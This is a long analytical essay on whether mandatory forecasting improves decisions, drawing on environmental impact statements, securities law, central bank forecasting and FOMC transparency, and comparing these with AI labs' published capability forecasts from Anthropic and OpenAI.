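Culhane, Friesema and Beecher carried out such a check in *Forecasts and Environmental Decisionmaking* (1987), comparing 239 forecasts from 29 environmental impact statements with what had happened. Most of the forecasts in the statements had no numbers. Few of the audited ones were plainly wrong, but fewer than a third were clearly close to the actual result. Many of the rest were too vague to classify with confidence. If an agency predicts that a dam will have "some effect" on fish, almost any outcome is consistent with the forecast.

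The statements may still have been useful, because preparing one could lead an agency to move a road or drop a bad project. An audit of predictions can't measure that benefit, but it suggests that a duty to predict and explain can be in force for years without producing many forecasts that outsiders can check. The EU Code is slightly more demanding, since forecasts under it should include a time.

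### How lawsuits shape the wording

Vague wording is also a defence against lawsuits. If an American company's published forecast turns out wrong and its share price falls, investors may sue, claiming the company misled them. By the 1990s, companies were complaining that this discouraged them from forecasting at all. Congress responded with the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, which created a "safe harbour" for forward-looking statements.

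The safe harbour gives a company two main defences. It can show that it identified the statement as forward-looking and gave "meaningful cautionary statements" about what could cause a different result. It can also win if the investors fail to prove that it knew the statement was false. Many courts treat these as alternatives, so good enough warnings can protect a forecast whatever the executives believed.

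This encourages companies to forecast and to attach warnings to each forecast. General warnings that the future is uncertain may not be enough, so lawyers add long lists of specific risks. A lab's lawyers might list chip shortages, failed training runs and new regulations without saying how likely each one was.

Courts also tend to dismiss claims over vaguely optimistic statements, reasoning that no reasonable investor would rely on them. A company that says it is "excited about the progress of our models" is therefore safer than one that gives a date without adequate warnings, though a specific forecast can be protected if it includes them.

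Congress excluded initial public offerings, in which a company first sells shares to the public, from the safe harbour. New investors know little about such a company, and its owners have a reason to exaggerate. Companies going public usually leave numerical projections out of the documents they give investors, and a lab in Anthropic's position has a legal reason to keep quiet about its forecasts when investors would most like to see them.

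The safe harbour covers lawsuits by investors but doesn't stop government agencies from bringing cases. A law requiring capability forecasts could offer broader protection, but only for forecasts with a date, a probability and resolution criteria. Lawyers would then have a reason to ask for precise wording.

### Whether forecasting makes companies better managed

The evidence above doesn't show whether companies that forecast make better decisions. *Management Forecast Quality and Capital Investment Decisions* (Goodman, Neamtiu and colleagues, 2014) found that American companies with more accurate earnings forecasts made better acquisitions and investments. Forecasting earnings and choosing investments both require managers to predict future income, so skill at one should help with the other.

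But a mandate might not create that skill. Good managers may be good at both forecasting and investing, and a company with steady customers will find it easier to predict its profits and choose its investments. Charoenwong and colleagues cite earlier research showing that more capable American managers are more likely to issue forecasts. A law would mainly add forecasts from companies that had chosen not to make them, and those companies might not improve.

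To find out, researchers would need to compare similar companies, some of which had to start forecasting while others didn't. A government could arrange this by introducing the requirement in stages, with a lottery to decide who goes first. Japan can't provide the comparison now because nearly every listed company there forecasts. Still, some Japanese companies seem to have cut investment to beat their own profit forecasts, and a lab might similarly take engineers away from security to deliver a model on the promised date.

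Companies can benefit from better forecasts without publishing them. Charoenwong, Kimura and colleagues (2022), in *Capital Budgeting, Uncertainty, and Misallocation*, built a model in which companies decide how much to learn about their own prospects before they set their investment budgets. The most productive companies have the strongest reason to learn, so more money goes where it will do the most good. When the researchers fitted the model to data on companies' expectations and plans, this learning substantially reduced the amount of badly invested money, though the cost of learning offset part of the gain.

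## What happened when central banks published forecasts

Central bankers also forecast things they partly control, but they don't sell shares or earn bonuses for beating a forecast. Many central banks publish predictions of inflation, growth and unemployment on a fixed schedule, and newspapers report the errors. Central banks also set interest rates, which affect all three. If a central bank expects inflation to be too high, it can make borrowing more expensive, which slows price rises over the next year or two.

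### How a fan chart works

Every three months, the Bank of England forecasts the British economy for the next three years. For about three decades it drew its main forecasts as fan charts, in which shaded bands around a central line widen with time. Bernanke, a former head of the American central bank, describes how staff made the charts in *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (2024), a review he wrote at the Bank's request.

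The staff began with the most likely path for a variable such as inflation. They set the width of the bands from the Bank's forecast errors since 2004, giving less weight to 2020. If the bands were right, inflation would end up inside the narrow central band 30% of the time and inside the whole fan 90% of the time. The Monetary Policy Committee, the nine people who set interest rates, could then widen the fan, or make it lopsided if they thought inflation was more likely to end up above the most likely path than below it.

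The Bank made a lopsided fan by joining halves of two normal curves with different widths. Suppose the most likely inflation rate is 2%, with a spread of 1 point below and 1.5 points above. The chance that inflation exceeds 2% is 1.5/(1 + 1.5), or 60%, and the average forecast is 2 + √(2/π) × (1.5 − 1), or about 2.4%. A lab can show the same imbalance with the percentiles in METR's template. In the invented entry, the 90th percentile is 14 months after the median and the 10th is 7 months before it.

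### The inflation that forecasters missed

British inflation peaked at 11.1% in late 2022, more than 8 percentage points above forecasts made in mid-2021, according to the Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026). The table, from Bernanke, compares typical errors in inflation forecasts made a year ahead (the square root of the average squared error, in percentage points).

| Forecaster | 2015–2019 | April 2021–September 2023 |
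| --- | --- | --- |
| Bank of England | 0.64 | 4.60 |
| European Central Bank | 0.67 | 4.99 |
| Sweden's Riksbank | 0.38 | 5.01 |
| Bank of Canada | 0.41 | 3.07 |
| Norges Bank (Norway) | 1.02 | 3.63 |
| Reserve Bank of New Zealand | 0.65 | 4.22 |
| Average of outside forecasters of British inflation | 0.62 | 4.67 |

The Bank forecast about as well as other central banks. Outside forecasters, who had no interest-rate decisions to defend, made almost the same errors about Britain, so it is hard to blame the Bank's miss on a wish to protect itself. Some of the similarity could come from outsiders copying the Bank's published forecasts, but the shocks, above all Russia's invasion of Ukraine, surprised nearly everyone.

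The Bank's errors had a correlation of 0.97 with the outsiders' errors, higher than the 0.8 in the earlier example of pooled forecasts. Averaging the two sets of forecasts would have reduced the typical error by less than 1%.

The figures also show that a range based on past errors can be far too narrow. With normally distributed errors of the size seen in 2015–2019, a 90% range for inflation a year ahead would have extended about 1.05 percentage points either side of the forecast. The typical error in the later period was more than four times that. The Bank's actual ranges were wider because they also drew on older errors, including those from the 2008 financial crisis. A lab that based its range on a few years of steady progress would have the same problem if progress suddenly sped up.

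Over the decade from 2015 to 2025, the Bank of England's forecasts were at least as accurate overall as outside forecasts and several statistical models. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about the Bank's inflation forecasts. But the Bank found that it had predicted too much unemployment since 2015, and that a formula using only past unemployment would have been more accurate up to a year ahead.

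### Why the Bank was slow to correct itself

Bernanke found the most serious problems in the Bank of England's tools. Some important software was out of date, the main economic model had significant shortcomings, and staff often had to move results between models by hand. They had little time to fix these problems because they were busy producing the next forecast. A forecasting requirement could create the same problem at an AI lab if the people who should be improving its methods spend their time on paperwork instead.

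The Bank also started each forecast from the previous one and made small changes for new data. Committee members' past adjustments stayed in unless someone removed them. Bernanke calls this "incrementalism" and warns that it can hide a fundamental problem with the models or a change in the economy. Updating an old forecast is quicker than building a new one, so the Bank could produce the predictable revisions that Nordhaus's test detects even if nobody there feared looking inconsistent. To avoid this, labs would need to rebuild some forecasts from scratch, not just be told that they are free to change their minds.

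*Central reservations* (Taylor, 2026), a speech by a member of the committee, gives a recent example. From February 2025 to February 2026, the Bank's inflation forecasts were repeatedly too high. One reason was that the Bank assumed interest rates would follow the path implied by financial markets, which was higher than most people really expected. Rates that high should have pushed inflation below the 2% target. For the forecast to end near 2%, the Bank had to include extra spending by households and businesses, which did not happen. The problem carried over from each forecast to the next.

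### Forecasts that depend on assumptions

The Bank of England's forecasts rest on assumptions about interest rates, energy prices and government policy that its rate-setting committee may not believe. In February 2021, for example, most people expected the government to extend its scheme for paying the wages of workers sent home during the pandemic. The government hadn't announced this yet, so the Bank assumed the scheme would end and forecast high unemployment. Bernanke concludes that such assumptions have sometimes led the committee to publish forecasts that its members almost certainly didn't consider the most reasonable.

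The published figure differed from what the forecasters believed, even though nobody was trying to mislead the public. The same problem could arise if labs' forecasts are conditional on a stated amount of computing power. If a lab privately doubts that it will get that much, its conditional forecast won't show when it expects the capability. A regulator should also ask for the lab's unconditional best guess.

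Conditional forecasts are still useful because the forecaster can later rerun them with the correct assumptions. The Bank of England did this for its 2022 inflation miss and found that energy prices explained about half of the error and other global factors explained most of the rest. Those shocks could not fully explain why inflation then stayed high. For some time after 2022, the Bank's forecasts of inflation and wages were repeatedly too low, which suggested that its models did not fully capture how British wages and prices respond to each other.

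A lab could rerun its forecasts in the same way. Suppose it forecasts that its best model will solve 20 of the 40 hacking challenges by December, assuming a new data centre opens in March. The data centre opens in September and the model solves 18, so the forecast looks slightly too optimistic. But when the lab reruns the forecast with the September opening, it gets 15. The delay should have lowered the result by five challenges, and the lab had underestimated its researchers by three. Without the rerun, it might have made its next forecast more pessimistic when it should have made it more optimistic.

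Some evidence also suggests that making forecasts helped the committee think. Past and present members told Bernanke that working through the forecast with staff prepared them well for deciding on interest rates and helped them find out where they disagreed. Supporters of a forecasting duty expect this benefit, but the evidence for it is members' own opinions, and the benefit came from private meetings rather than from publication.

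### What the Bank has changed

Bernanke advised the Bank of England to drop its fan charts because the committee's adjustments to them had little basis in data, and journalists and the public mostly ignored them. He recommended that the Bank instead publish its record of errors, a written discussion of risks, and a few scenarios showing how the economy might develop under different assumptions.

The Bank has since removed the charts. Its main forecast, which used to represent the committee's "best collective judgement", is now a staff proposal that a majority of members accept as a reasonable baseline. In January 2026 the Bank published its first full evaluation under the new approach, along with the code, so outsiders can repeat the calculations.

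By April 2026, war in the Middle East had made energy prices very uncertain, and the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) for that month contained three scenarios and no central forecast. In the mildest scenario, inflation peaked at a little over 3.5% at the end of the year, according to Reuters (2026). Taylor notes that the only comparable case in recent memory was May 2020, when the Bank replaced its forecast with a single "illustrative scenario". The Bank had resumed publishing a central projection by July, when its *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) came with a spreadsheet of the projection's figures.

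Scenarios can show how the committee would respond to different events without suggesting that it knows more than it does. But nobody can score three scenarios without probabilities. Whatever the Bank's reasons, it withheld its best guess when people were least certain what would happen, which is also when a lab gains most from being vague. Taylor argues that the staff still need a central forecast to build scenarios around, and that "even if one takes out the fan chart, the fan is still there". In June, Taylor published what the traditional April forecast would have looked like.

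The Bank has therefore become better at examining its old forecasts, but it has made some of its new ones harder to check. The review's effect on forecast accuracy isn't yet clear, and people who follow the Bank closely disagree about what it should do next. Aikman and Barwell (2026) report discussions of whether staff should be responsible for the forecast and whether the committee should publish the interest rates it expects to set. A regulator that lets labs submit scenarios could avoid part of the Bank's problem by requiring a probability for each one.

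### Predicting your own decisions

Since 2007, Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, has published the interest rates it expects to set, with a range around them based on past forecast errors. This closely parallels a lab forecasting its own models, since the Riksbank alone sets the rates it is predicting.

The Riksbank still predicted its own interest rate badly. It raised the rate from 0.25% to 2% in 2010 and 2011, then spent several years cutting it while its published forecasts kept showing rises. The Riksbank's *Minutes of Monetary Policy Meeting* (2015) for April of that year record a rate of −0.25% and a forecast of slow increases beginning in the second half of 2016. The bank instead cut the rate further, to −0.5%, and didn't raise it until the end of 2018.

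The Riksbank sets the interest rate it forecasts, but this control helped its forecasts less than one might expect because it was responding to inflation, which stayed lower than it had forecast. Similarly, a lab decides when to train a model but can't decide how capable the model will be. The Riksbank (2015) calls its published interest rate path "a forecast, not a promise". This makes it easier to change course, but it also means that the path won't prevent a bad decision.

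The dispute over Sweden's rate rises shows that a forecast may do little to constrain the people who publish it. The Swedish parliament commissioned *Review of the Riksbank's Monetary Policy 2010-2015* (Goodfriend and King, 2015) from the economist Marvin Goodfriend and Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England. The review criticised the Riksbank's decisions after 2011 but accepted the earlier rises, which came when the economy was growing again.

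Lars Svensson, who had voted for lower rates as a member of the Riksbank's board, disagreed. His *Response to Goodfriend and King's review of Riksbank monetary policy 2010-2015* points out that even in 2010 the Riksbank's own forecasts showed inflation below target and unemployment far above a sustainable level. Both suggested that rates should be lower. His *Two serious mistakes in the Goodfriend and King review* adds that unemployment was then about 9%, and that the reviewers had confused a growing economy with one that had recovered.

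If Svensson is right, the majority made a decision that its own published forecast counted against. Publication let critics identify the conflict and press the board to explain it, but it didn't produce the better decision that Svensson wanted, even though a colleague was arguing for it in the board's meetings. A lab's board could likewise approve a training run after reading a forecast that a dangerous capability will arrive before the lab's security is ready.

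### The Federal Reserve's dots

The US central bank, the Federal Reserve, publishes individual forecasts instead of one agreed path. Every three months, each member of its rate-setting group anonymously marks the interest rate they think appropriate for each of the next few years, which may differ from the rate they expect the Federal Reserve to set. The resulting chart is known as the dot plot.

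In June 2026, 18 of 19 Fed officials submitted dots for the Fed's chart of interest-rate forecasts. Saphir (2026) reported in *Fed chief Warsh skips rate-path 'dot,' launches communications review* that the new chair, Kevin Warsh, had declined to submit one and had started a review of how the Fed communicates. Hoffman (2026) argued in *The Fed's forecasts keep missing, so it may stop making them* that Warsh was probably right to think the dots more trouble than they are worth. The Fed has kept them so far and published another set in September, again without one from Warsh, according to Bureaucracy Times' *The Dots Say What Warsh Would Not* (2026).

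The dots in the Fed's chart show disagreement that a single official forecast would hide, but the chart now lacks the view of the Fed's most influential member. Similarly, anonymous estimates from a lab's staff would be less useful without one from the chief executive, who may decide when to train the next model.

### Whether policymakers out-predict their staff

If the people in charge publish forecasts that differ from their experts', someone can later check whether the changes helped. In *The FOMC versus the Staff*, Romer and Romer (2008) ran this check on the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), the Fed's rate-setting group. Its members normally see a forecast from the Fed's own economists before making theirs, so they could have copied it.

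Romer and Romer looked for the best way to combine the two forecasts:

outcome = a + b × (staff forecast) + c × (policymakers' forecast)

If both groups had useful information, *b* (the weight on the staff's forecast) and *c* (the weight on the policymakers' forecast) would both be above zero. For inflation and unemployment, *b* was close to one and *c* was close to zero. So if the staff forecast inflation of 3% and the policymakers forecast 4%, someone who knew both figures should have said 3%. The results for economic growth were less clear.

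The differences between the forecasts also helped predict unusual changes in interest rates. Policymakers therefore seem to have acted partly on adjustments that made their forecasts no better. If the same is true of AI labs, an executive who changes the researchers' date before signing the official forecast could harm both the forecast and the decisions based on it.

The economists Martin Ellison and Thomas Sargent replied that Romer and Romer had misunderstood what policymakers were forecasting. They argued that the FOMC didn't fully trust its models, so its forecasts described a bad but plausible case, and it chose interest rates that would work tolerably well even then. If inflation will most likely be 3% but 4% would do much more damage, a cautious committee might plan for 4%. Its forecasts would then be less accurate than its staff's, even if it hadn't judged the economy badly. This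 would also explain why the committee acted on its forecasts.

The reply is coherent, but it could excuse almost any overly gloomy forecast, much like the "right mistake" defence of false alarms. Here too, asking a lab for several percentiles of its forecast would help a regulator tell caution from poor judgment.

There is also some evidence that policymakers have improved. Christina Romer told the Minneapolis Fed that the original study was a first pass with limited data. In *The FOMC versus the staff, revisited*, Binder and Wetzel (2018) found that policymakers did improve on staff forecasts in more recent years, especially when the economy was weak or uncertain. Lab executives might likewise improve on their researchers' forecasts when AI progress departs from its usual pattern. A lab could find out by keeping both groups' forecasts and scoring them separately.

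### The meetings that turned out to be on the record

The best evidence on how publicity affects judgment comes from an unplanned change at the FOMC. Its staff had long recorded meetings to help them write the minutes, and had kept typed transcripts that most members apparently didn't know about. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, Chair Alan Greenspan revealed that the transcripts existed. The committee soon agreed to publish them after a five-year delay. Woolley and Gardner's *The effect of "sunshine" on policy deliberation* describes how the releases came to cover secret meetings going back to the 1970s.

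Researchers normally can't compare private discussions with public ones because they have no record of the private ones. In this case, they could compare what members had said when they thought their words would stay private with what the same committee said once it knew the public would eventually read them. Greenspan expected the change to do harm. He told senators that members would stop offering half-formed ideas and that the record would become "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

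### Less dissent

*Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage 2008) starts with a model of committee members who care about their careers as well as about getting the decision right. Disagreeing in public is risky for them, because if the majority proves correct, everyone can see who was wrong. If the meeting is private, outsiders can't tell who made the mistake.

They tested this by using the transcripts to record when members spoke against the proposed interest rate. This measures disagreement better than formal votes do, since a member can argue against a proposal and then vote for it to avoid conflict. After 1993, members became less willing to voice dissent.

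Something else might also have changed in the mid-1990s. If the economy became easier to interpret, for instance, members would have had less to argue about. Figures on formal votes also suggest that transcripts weren't the only influence. The table shows yearly averages, calculated from totals in Calomiris (2020), for the Fed's governors, who work in Washington with the chair, and for the presidents of its regional banks.

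| Dissenting votes per year | 1957–1993 | 1994–2013 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Governors | 5.5 | 0.2 |
| Regional presidents | 4.6 | 3.6 |

Dissent by governors almost disappeared, while dissent by presidents fell by only about a fifth. The transcripts covered both groups, so publicity alone can't explain the difference. Calomiris suggests that members settle potentially embarrassing disagreements outside the meeting, which would be easier for the governors because they work in the same building. If so, some of the missing dissent may have moved to unrecorded conversations. Staff at a lab that had to hand over records of its forecasting meetings might also settle their disagreements elsewhere.

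### Better preparation

*Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) looks for both a benefit and a cost of transparency. Members who expect an audience might prepare more thoroughly (discipline) but also avoid saying anything unusual (conformity).

To separate these effects from other changes in the 1990s, Hansen and colleagues compared members with different amounts of experience. Newcomers have reputations to build, so publicity should affect them more than it affects long-serving members. A change in the economy, by contrast, should affect everyone at the meeting. The method, known as difference-in-differences, works like this, with invented figures for the number of questions each person asks at a meeting:

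| | Before 1993 | After 1993 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Newcomers | 4 | 2 | −2 |
| Long-serving members | 4 | 3 | −1 |

Everyone asks fewer questions, perhaps because the economy is calmer. The number falls by one more among newcomers, who have more at stake, and that extra drop is the estimated effect of publicity on them. The actual study measured experience in years instead of dividing people into two groups, and it adjusted for each person's usual habits and for anything that affected a whole meeting.

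The researchers counted features of members' remarks, such as questions and references to data. They also used a program that finds groups of words that tend to appear together, such as "oil", "price" and "barrel", and treats each group as a topic. From these topics, they calculated how many topics each member covered and how closely the member's choice of topics matched Greenspan's.

They found both effects, in different parts of the meeting. After 1993, newcomers covered more topics and cited more figures in the first part, where members described the state of the economy, which suggests that they had prepared more. In the second part, where members debated what to do about interest rates, newcomers joined in less, asked fewer questions, covered fewer topics and sounded more like Greenspan.

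Hansen and colleagues measured each member's influence by checking whether the topics that member raised came up later in what others said. Newcomers became more influential after 1993. The researchers conclude that discipline outweighed conformity, since other members seem to have found the newcomers' contributions more worth discussing.

### How the two studies fit together

The studies are compatible. Both found that publicity made people less willing to challenge the proposed decision, and Hansen and colleagues also found that people brought better evidence to the meeting. Their method compares how newcomers and long-serving members changed, so it can't detect a change that affected both groups equally. It therefore can't show that Meade and Stasavage were wrong about the overall fall in dissent.

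Neither study shows that the committee made better decisions, because a member can influence colleagues with a well-prepared argument that turns out to be wrong. The members' reasoning became public, but they did not have to publish a new forecast under their own names. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how a lab might discuss a forecast than of which date it would publish.

The Fed's experience still gives a regulator some guidance about what to put on the record. Publicity helped the first part of the Fed's meetings, which resembles a lab's written evidence for a forecast, but harmed the second part, which is closer to an argument over whether to delay a training run. The EU Code asks labs for written justifications but not for records of their internal debates, which seems right. But a junior researcher may still keep quiet if the company's lawyers warn that any message could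 end up in court.

Warsh recommended a similar division in a 2014 review for the Bank of England, before he became chair of the Fed. The committee would first debate freely, with no published transcript, and then hold a second meeting to explain and make its decision. The transcript of the second meeting would be released eight years later. Hays reports in *Meade Wonders If Warsh's 2014 BOE Study Could Presage Changes* that Ellen Meade, who spent much of her career at the Fed, now expects Warsh to encourage more open debate there too.

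Fed policymakers changed their behaviour even though nobody outside the Fed would read their words for five years. This also suggests that labs' forecasters would still worry about blame if their forecasts stayed confidential until the forecast dates had passed.

### Where labs differ

Central banks get much more feedback than labs do. Official figures for inflation come out every month, and between February 2015 and August 2025 the Bank of England made 43 rounds of forecasts. It still predicted too much unemployment throughout that period. A lab with four timelines and perhaps one result every year or two would find such a bias much harder to notice, which is a reason to doubt that labs would learn from their scores. Short-range questions like those in forecasting tournaments would narrow the gap in feedback.

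Central banks also have public goals. Everyone knew the Riksbank's inflation target, so Svensson could argue from its forecast that it should lower rates. Labs have no agreed level of acceptable risk, so outsiders can't infer what a lab should do from its forecast that a dangerous capability will arrive next year. But the lack of an agreed level may also make labs' forecasts more honest. A central bank with a 2% target that forecasts 4% inflation in three years is admitting that its policy will fail, so it is under pressure to forecast something close to 2%. A lab has no official date by which a capability should arrive, though a promise to investors could put similar pressure on its forecasts.

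The Bank of England benefits when people understand and believe its forecasts, because businesses and investors then adjust their plans in ways that help control inflation. No rival central bank gains an advantage from reading them. A lab that publishes a detailed forecast, however, may reveal a promising method or the size of its next training run to competitors. Central banks are therefore likely to be more open than labs, and the success of their publications is weak evidence that labs would publish anything as informative. This difference in openness matters less for forecasts that go only to a regulator.

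Central banks don't lose customers or funding when they publish an unwelcome forecast. They can still be embarrassed, and the FOMC's newcomers became more cautious with only their reputations at risk. A lab's staff have to protect the company's revenue as well as their reputations, so its published forecasts will probably be further from its beliefs than a central bank's are. But money may make the lab's private forecasts more accurate. A lab that misjudges the next two years can waste billions on computing power, so its executives have a strong reason to want an accurate estimate, even if they would rather not share it.

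## How AI developers' own forecasts have fared

The EU Code doesn't require AI companies to publish the timelines they send to the AI Office, so outsiders can't tell whether those timelines are careful probability distributions or brief statements written by lawyers. Outsiders can check the companies' predictions in interviews, blog posts and investor documents, but these rarely give firm dates. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, published in late 2025, the AI safety research group Redwood Research noted that Anthropic was the only AI company it knew of with an official timeline for AGI.

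The table lists seven predictions that outsiders can try to check. A forecast is what a company expects to happen, as distinct from a goal, which is what it will try to achieve.

| Who and when | Prediction | Deadline | Kind | Result by early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dario Amodei (Anthropic), March 2025 | AI will write 90% of code | September 2025 | Forecast | Late |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI "may" write essentially all code | March 2026 | Forecast | Unresolvable, because of "may" |
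| Anthropic, March 2025 | "Powerful AI" will emerge | Early 2027 | Forecast | Still open |
| OpenAI, June 2025 | Upcoming models will reach "High" capability in biology | None | Forecast | Unresolvable, though OpenAI took precautions a month later |
| OpenAI, autumn 2025 | An AI research intern | September 2026 | Goal | Met on time, by OpenAI's own measurements |
| OpenAI, autumn 2025 | A fully automated AI researcher | March 2028 | Goal | Still open |
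| Anthropic, November 2026 | AI will double the company's rate of progress | None | Forecast | Unresolvable |

A company can set a goal that it privately thinks it has a 40% chance of reaching, so missing the goal wouldn't show that it had misjudged anything. Any of the seven statements could also be marketing, because AI companies benefit when customers and investors expect rapid progress. Readers can't tell from the wording alone which ones the speaker believed.

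### The forecast about AI-written code

Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) quotes Amodei's March 2025 prediction that AI would be "writing 90% of the code" within three to six months. The prediction was more precise than most executives' forecasts because it included a number and a deadline. But Amodei didn't specify whose code he meant, or whether a throwaway script counts as much as code that goes into a product.

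The 90% forecast was badly wrong for the software industry as a whole. After the deadline had passed, The Information asked Anthropic's own chatbot, Claude, to grade it. Claude gave it an F, estimating from industry surveys that AI generated about 40% of all code and only 20% to 25% of the code that reached production. A chatbot's reading of surveys is weak evidence, but both estimates are far below 90%.

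When Amodei forecast that AI would write 90% of code, he may have meant only Anthropic's code. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* used this more charitable reading and still concluded, seven months after the forecast, that it hadn't come true. Amodei defended the forecast by saying that AI wrote 90% of the code on many of Anthropic's teams, though not all.

The company as a whole reached 90% later. Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to Infobae's account of the company's filing to sell shares. If Redwood Research was right about October 2025, Anthropic crossed the threshold between 7 and 18 months after Amodei spoke. His forecast was therefore too early, but the same forecast with an 18-month deadline would now look very good. Daring Fireball had expected the prediction to "make for a laugh" a year later,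 but then judged it only somewhat wrong.

Regulators would have learned little even from a clear result, because the share of code that AI writes doesn't show how much faster people work. If writing code takes up a quarter of an engineer's time and AI makes that part instantaneous, the engineer still spends the other three-quarters on meetings, design and testing, and so works only 1.33 times as fast. In late 2025, Anthropic's staff reported a similar speedup of 20% to 40% from using Claude, which by Redwood Research's estimate was probably writing most of the code they kept at the time.

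### OpenAI's research intern

In autumn 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was on track to have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 (Bellan, 2025, *Sam Altman says openai will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028*). OpenAI announced on 6 September, in *Research acceleration* (2026), that it had reached this goal "according to our measurements". It defined an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

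Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had set the goal, defined it, taken the measurements and published the assessment itself. Much of the evidence also concerned how heavily staff used AI agents. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at OpenAI's public prices, and agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day of human work. These figures measure effort rather than the quality of the work.

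OpenAI also used an AI system to judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But a researcher had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

Usually needing help with a day's work is compatible with OpenAI's definition, because human interns need supervision too. A sceptic could equally argue that a system that needs this help isn't ready for tasks lasting several days. OpenAI could have prevented this argument in 2025 by giving an outside evaluator a set of several-day tasks, a required success rate, and a limit on how often people could step in.

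OpenAI could also direct staff and computing power towards the goal, so meeting it on time is weaker evidence of foresight than correctly predicting something the company didn't control.

Bellan reported the deadline for the second goal as "by 2028", which many readers would take to mean before the end of 2027, but OpenAI now gives the date as March 2028.

### A forecast that comes due in 2027

In March 2025, Anthropic told the White House's science office that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. It said these systems would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. In an earlier essay, its CEO, Dario Amodei, wrote that they would work independently for days or weeks, and that a company could run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed.

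Redwood Research supplied the missing resolution criteria. It reads "powerful AI" as AI that could do nearly all AI research without human help, nearly all the remote scientific work at any one company in most fields, and the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. If AI systems obviously can't do any of these things by the start of July 2027, the forecast was wrong.

Anthropic didn't give a probability either. "We expect" suggests more than 50%, but the company and Amodei have also used weaker words such as "could". Redwood Research assumed that Anthropic meant about 50% and put its own estimate at 6%.

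| Forecast | Brier score if powerful AI arrives in time | Brier score if it does not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 6% | 0.88 | 0.004 |

The 6% forecast has the better expected score if the true chance is below 28%, halfway between the two estimates. One result isn't enough to tell which forecaster judged better.

People who need to prepare for powerful AI can't wait until July 2027 to find out whether Anthropic was right, so Redwood Research worked backwards from March 2027 to estimate what should happen before then if it was. It did this by compressing the timeline in *AI 2027* to 60% of its length.

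| Date | What Anthropic's forecast would imply for its research engineers |
| --- | --- |
| March 2026 | AI makes them 1.8 times as fast |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times |
| September 2026 | Around 5 times |
| December 2026 | AI can do nearly all of their work |

Redwood Research itself expected a speed-up of only about 2 times by early 2027. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that in informal polls in October 2026, Anthropic's staff said the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. The polls covered more than engineering, and METR treated them as very loose evidence. Even if the staff overestimated their speed by a factor of two, the result would be closer to the bold timeline than to the sceptical one.

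Anthropic's full forecast could still prove wrong. When it released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, Anthropic wrote that the model didn't seem close to replacing all of the company's research scientists and engineers.

### Which forecasts people remember

Seven predictions from two companies are too few to show whether AI developers are well calibrated. They also aren't a fair sample, because people chose which predictions to track or publicize. Daring Fireball saved Amodei's forecast to check later because it looked likely to fail, and OpenAI announced its own success on its website.

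If a lab makes 40 forecasts and half of them come true, critics who remember half of the misses and a tenth of the hits will recall ten misses and two hits, and conclude that the lab is right 17% of the time. Publicity staff at the lab with the opposite habit will list ten hits and two misses, for a success rate of 83%. Both lists would be accurate, but neither would give a reliable estimate of how often the lab is right.

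The known predictions are also mostly about coding and AI research, where labs use their own models most. A lab that forecasts these well could still forecast biology poorly. The timelines that signatories must produce under the EU Code would be a better sample, because they cover every risk a company is required to assess, whether or not the answer is interesting.

### How outsiders did on similar questions

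Independent forecasters, who have no products to advertise, have also made large errors, often by expecting progress to come later than it did. In a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, most of the biology experts and superforecasters predicted that AI would not match a top team of virologists on a test of practical laboratory problems until after 2030. Testing then showed that OpenAI's o3 model, released in April 2025, had already done so.

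The error mattered because the experts' median estimate of the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people rose from 0.3% to 1.5% once AI had this ability. AI already had it, though they didn't know, so the higher estimate already applied. Anyone could have discovered this by giving the test to the latest models, so a forecasting exercise should begin by measuring what existing systems can do.

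Outsiders also underestimated how much AI would speed up AI research. In the commentary *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR later estimated that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz considers this several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, even though the *AI 2027* team had found that progress in 2025 ran behind their predictions.

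Part of the explanation is access to inside information. An outsider who saw only Anthropic's released models could argue that one unusually strong model had caused a single jump and that the underlying rate hadn't changed. Scores for unreleased models made a lasting acceleration look more plausible. This supports giving independent forecasters inside information, but it doesn't show that labs forecast better than outsiders. Amodei had inside information about Claude, and his deadline for the code forecast was still too early.

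### The year Anthropic crossed its threshold

The best-documented case so far concerns a threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for deciding which safeguards its models need. To meet the threshold, the company must either build a model that could replace all of its researchers at a competitive cost, or "observe or expect" that AI capabilities are improving twice as fast as they would without AI's help. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes how the company's statements about this threshold changed.

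| Date in 2026 | Document | What Anthropic wrote |
| --- | --- | --- |
| August | Public risk report | AI was speeding up progress by less than a factor of 2 |
| 26 October | Filing to sell shares | It might not notice a large acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | First amendment | It had missed such an acceleration in the past, and might "imminently" meet the threshold |
| 9 November | Report on Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model had probably not met the threshold |
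| 10 November | Second amendment | The company had met the threshold |

The last two rows are compatible because the report covers a single model, while the filing covers the company's overall progress. Anthropic based its decision on "what we expect from future models" and its rate of progress, rather than on what it had seen current models do.

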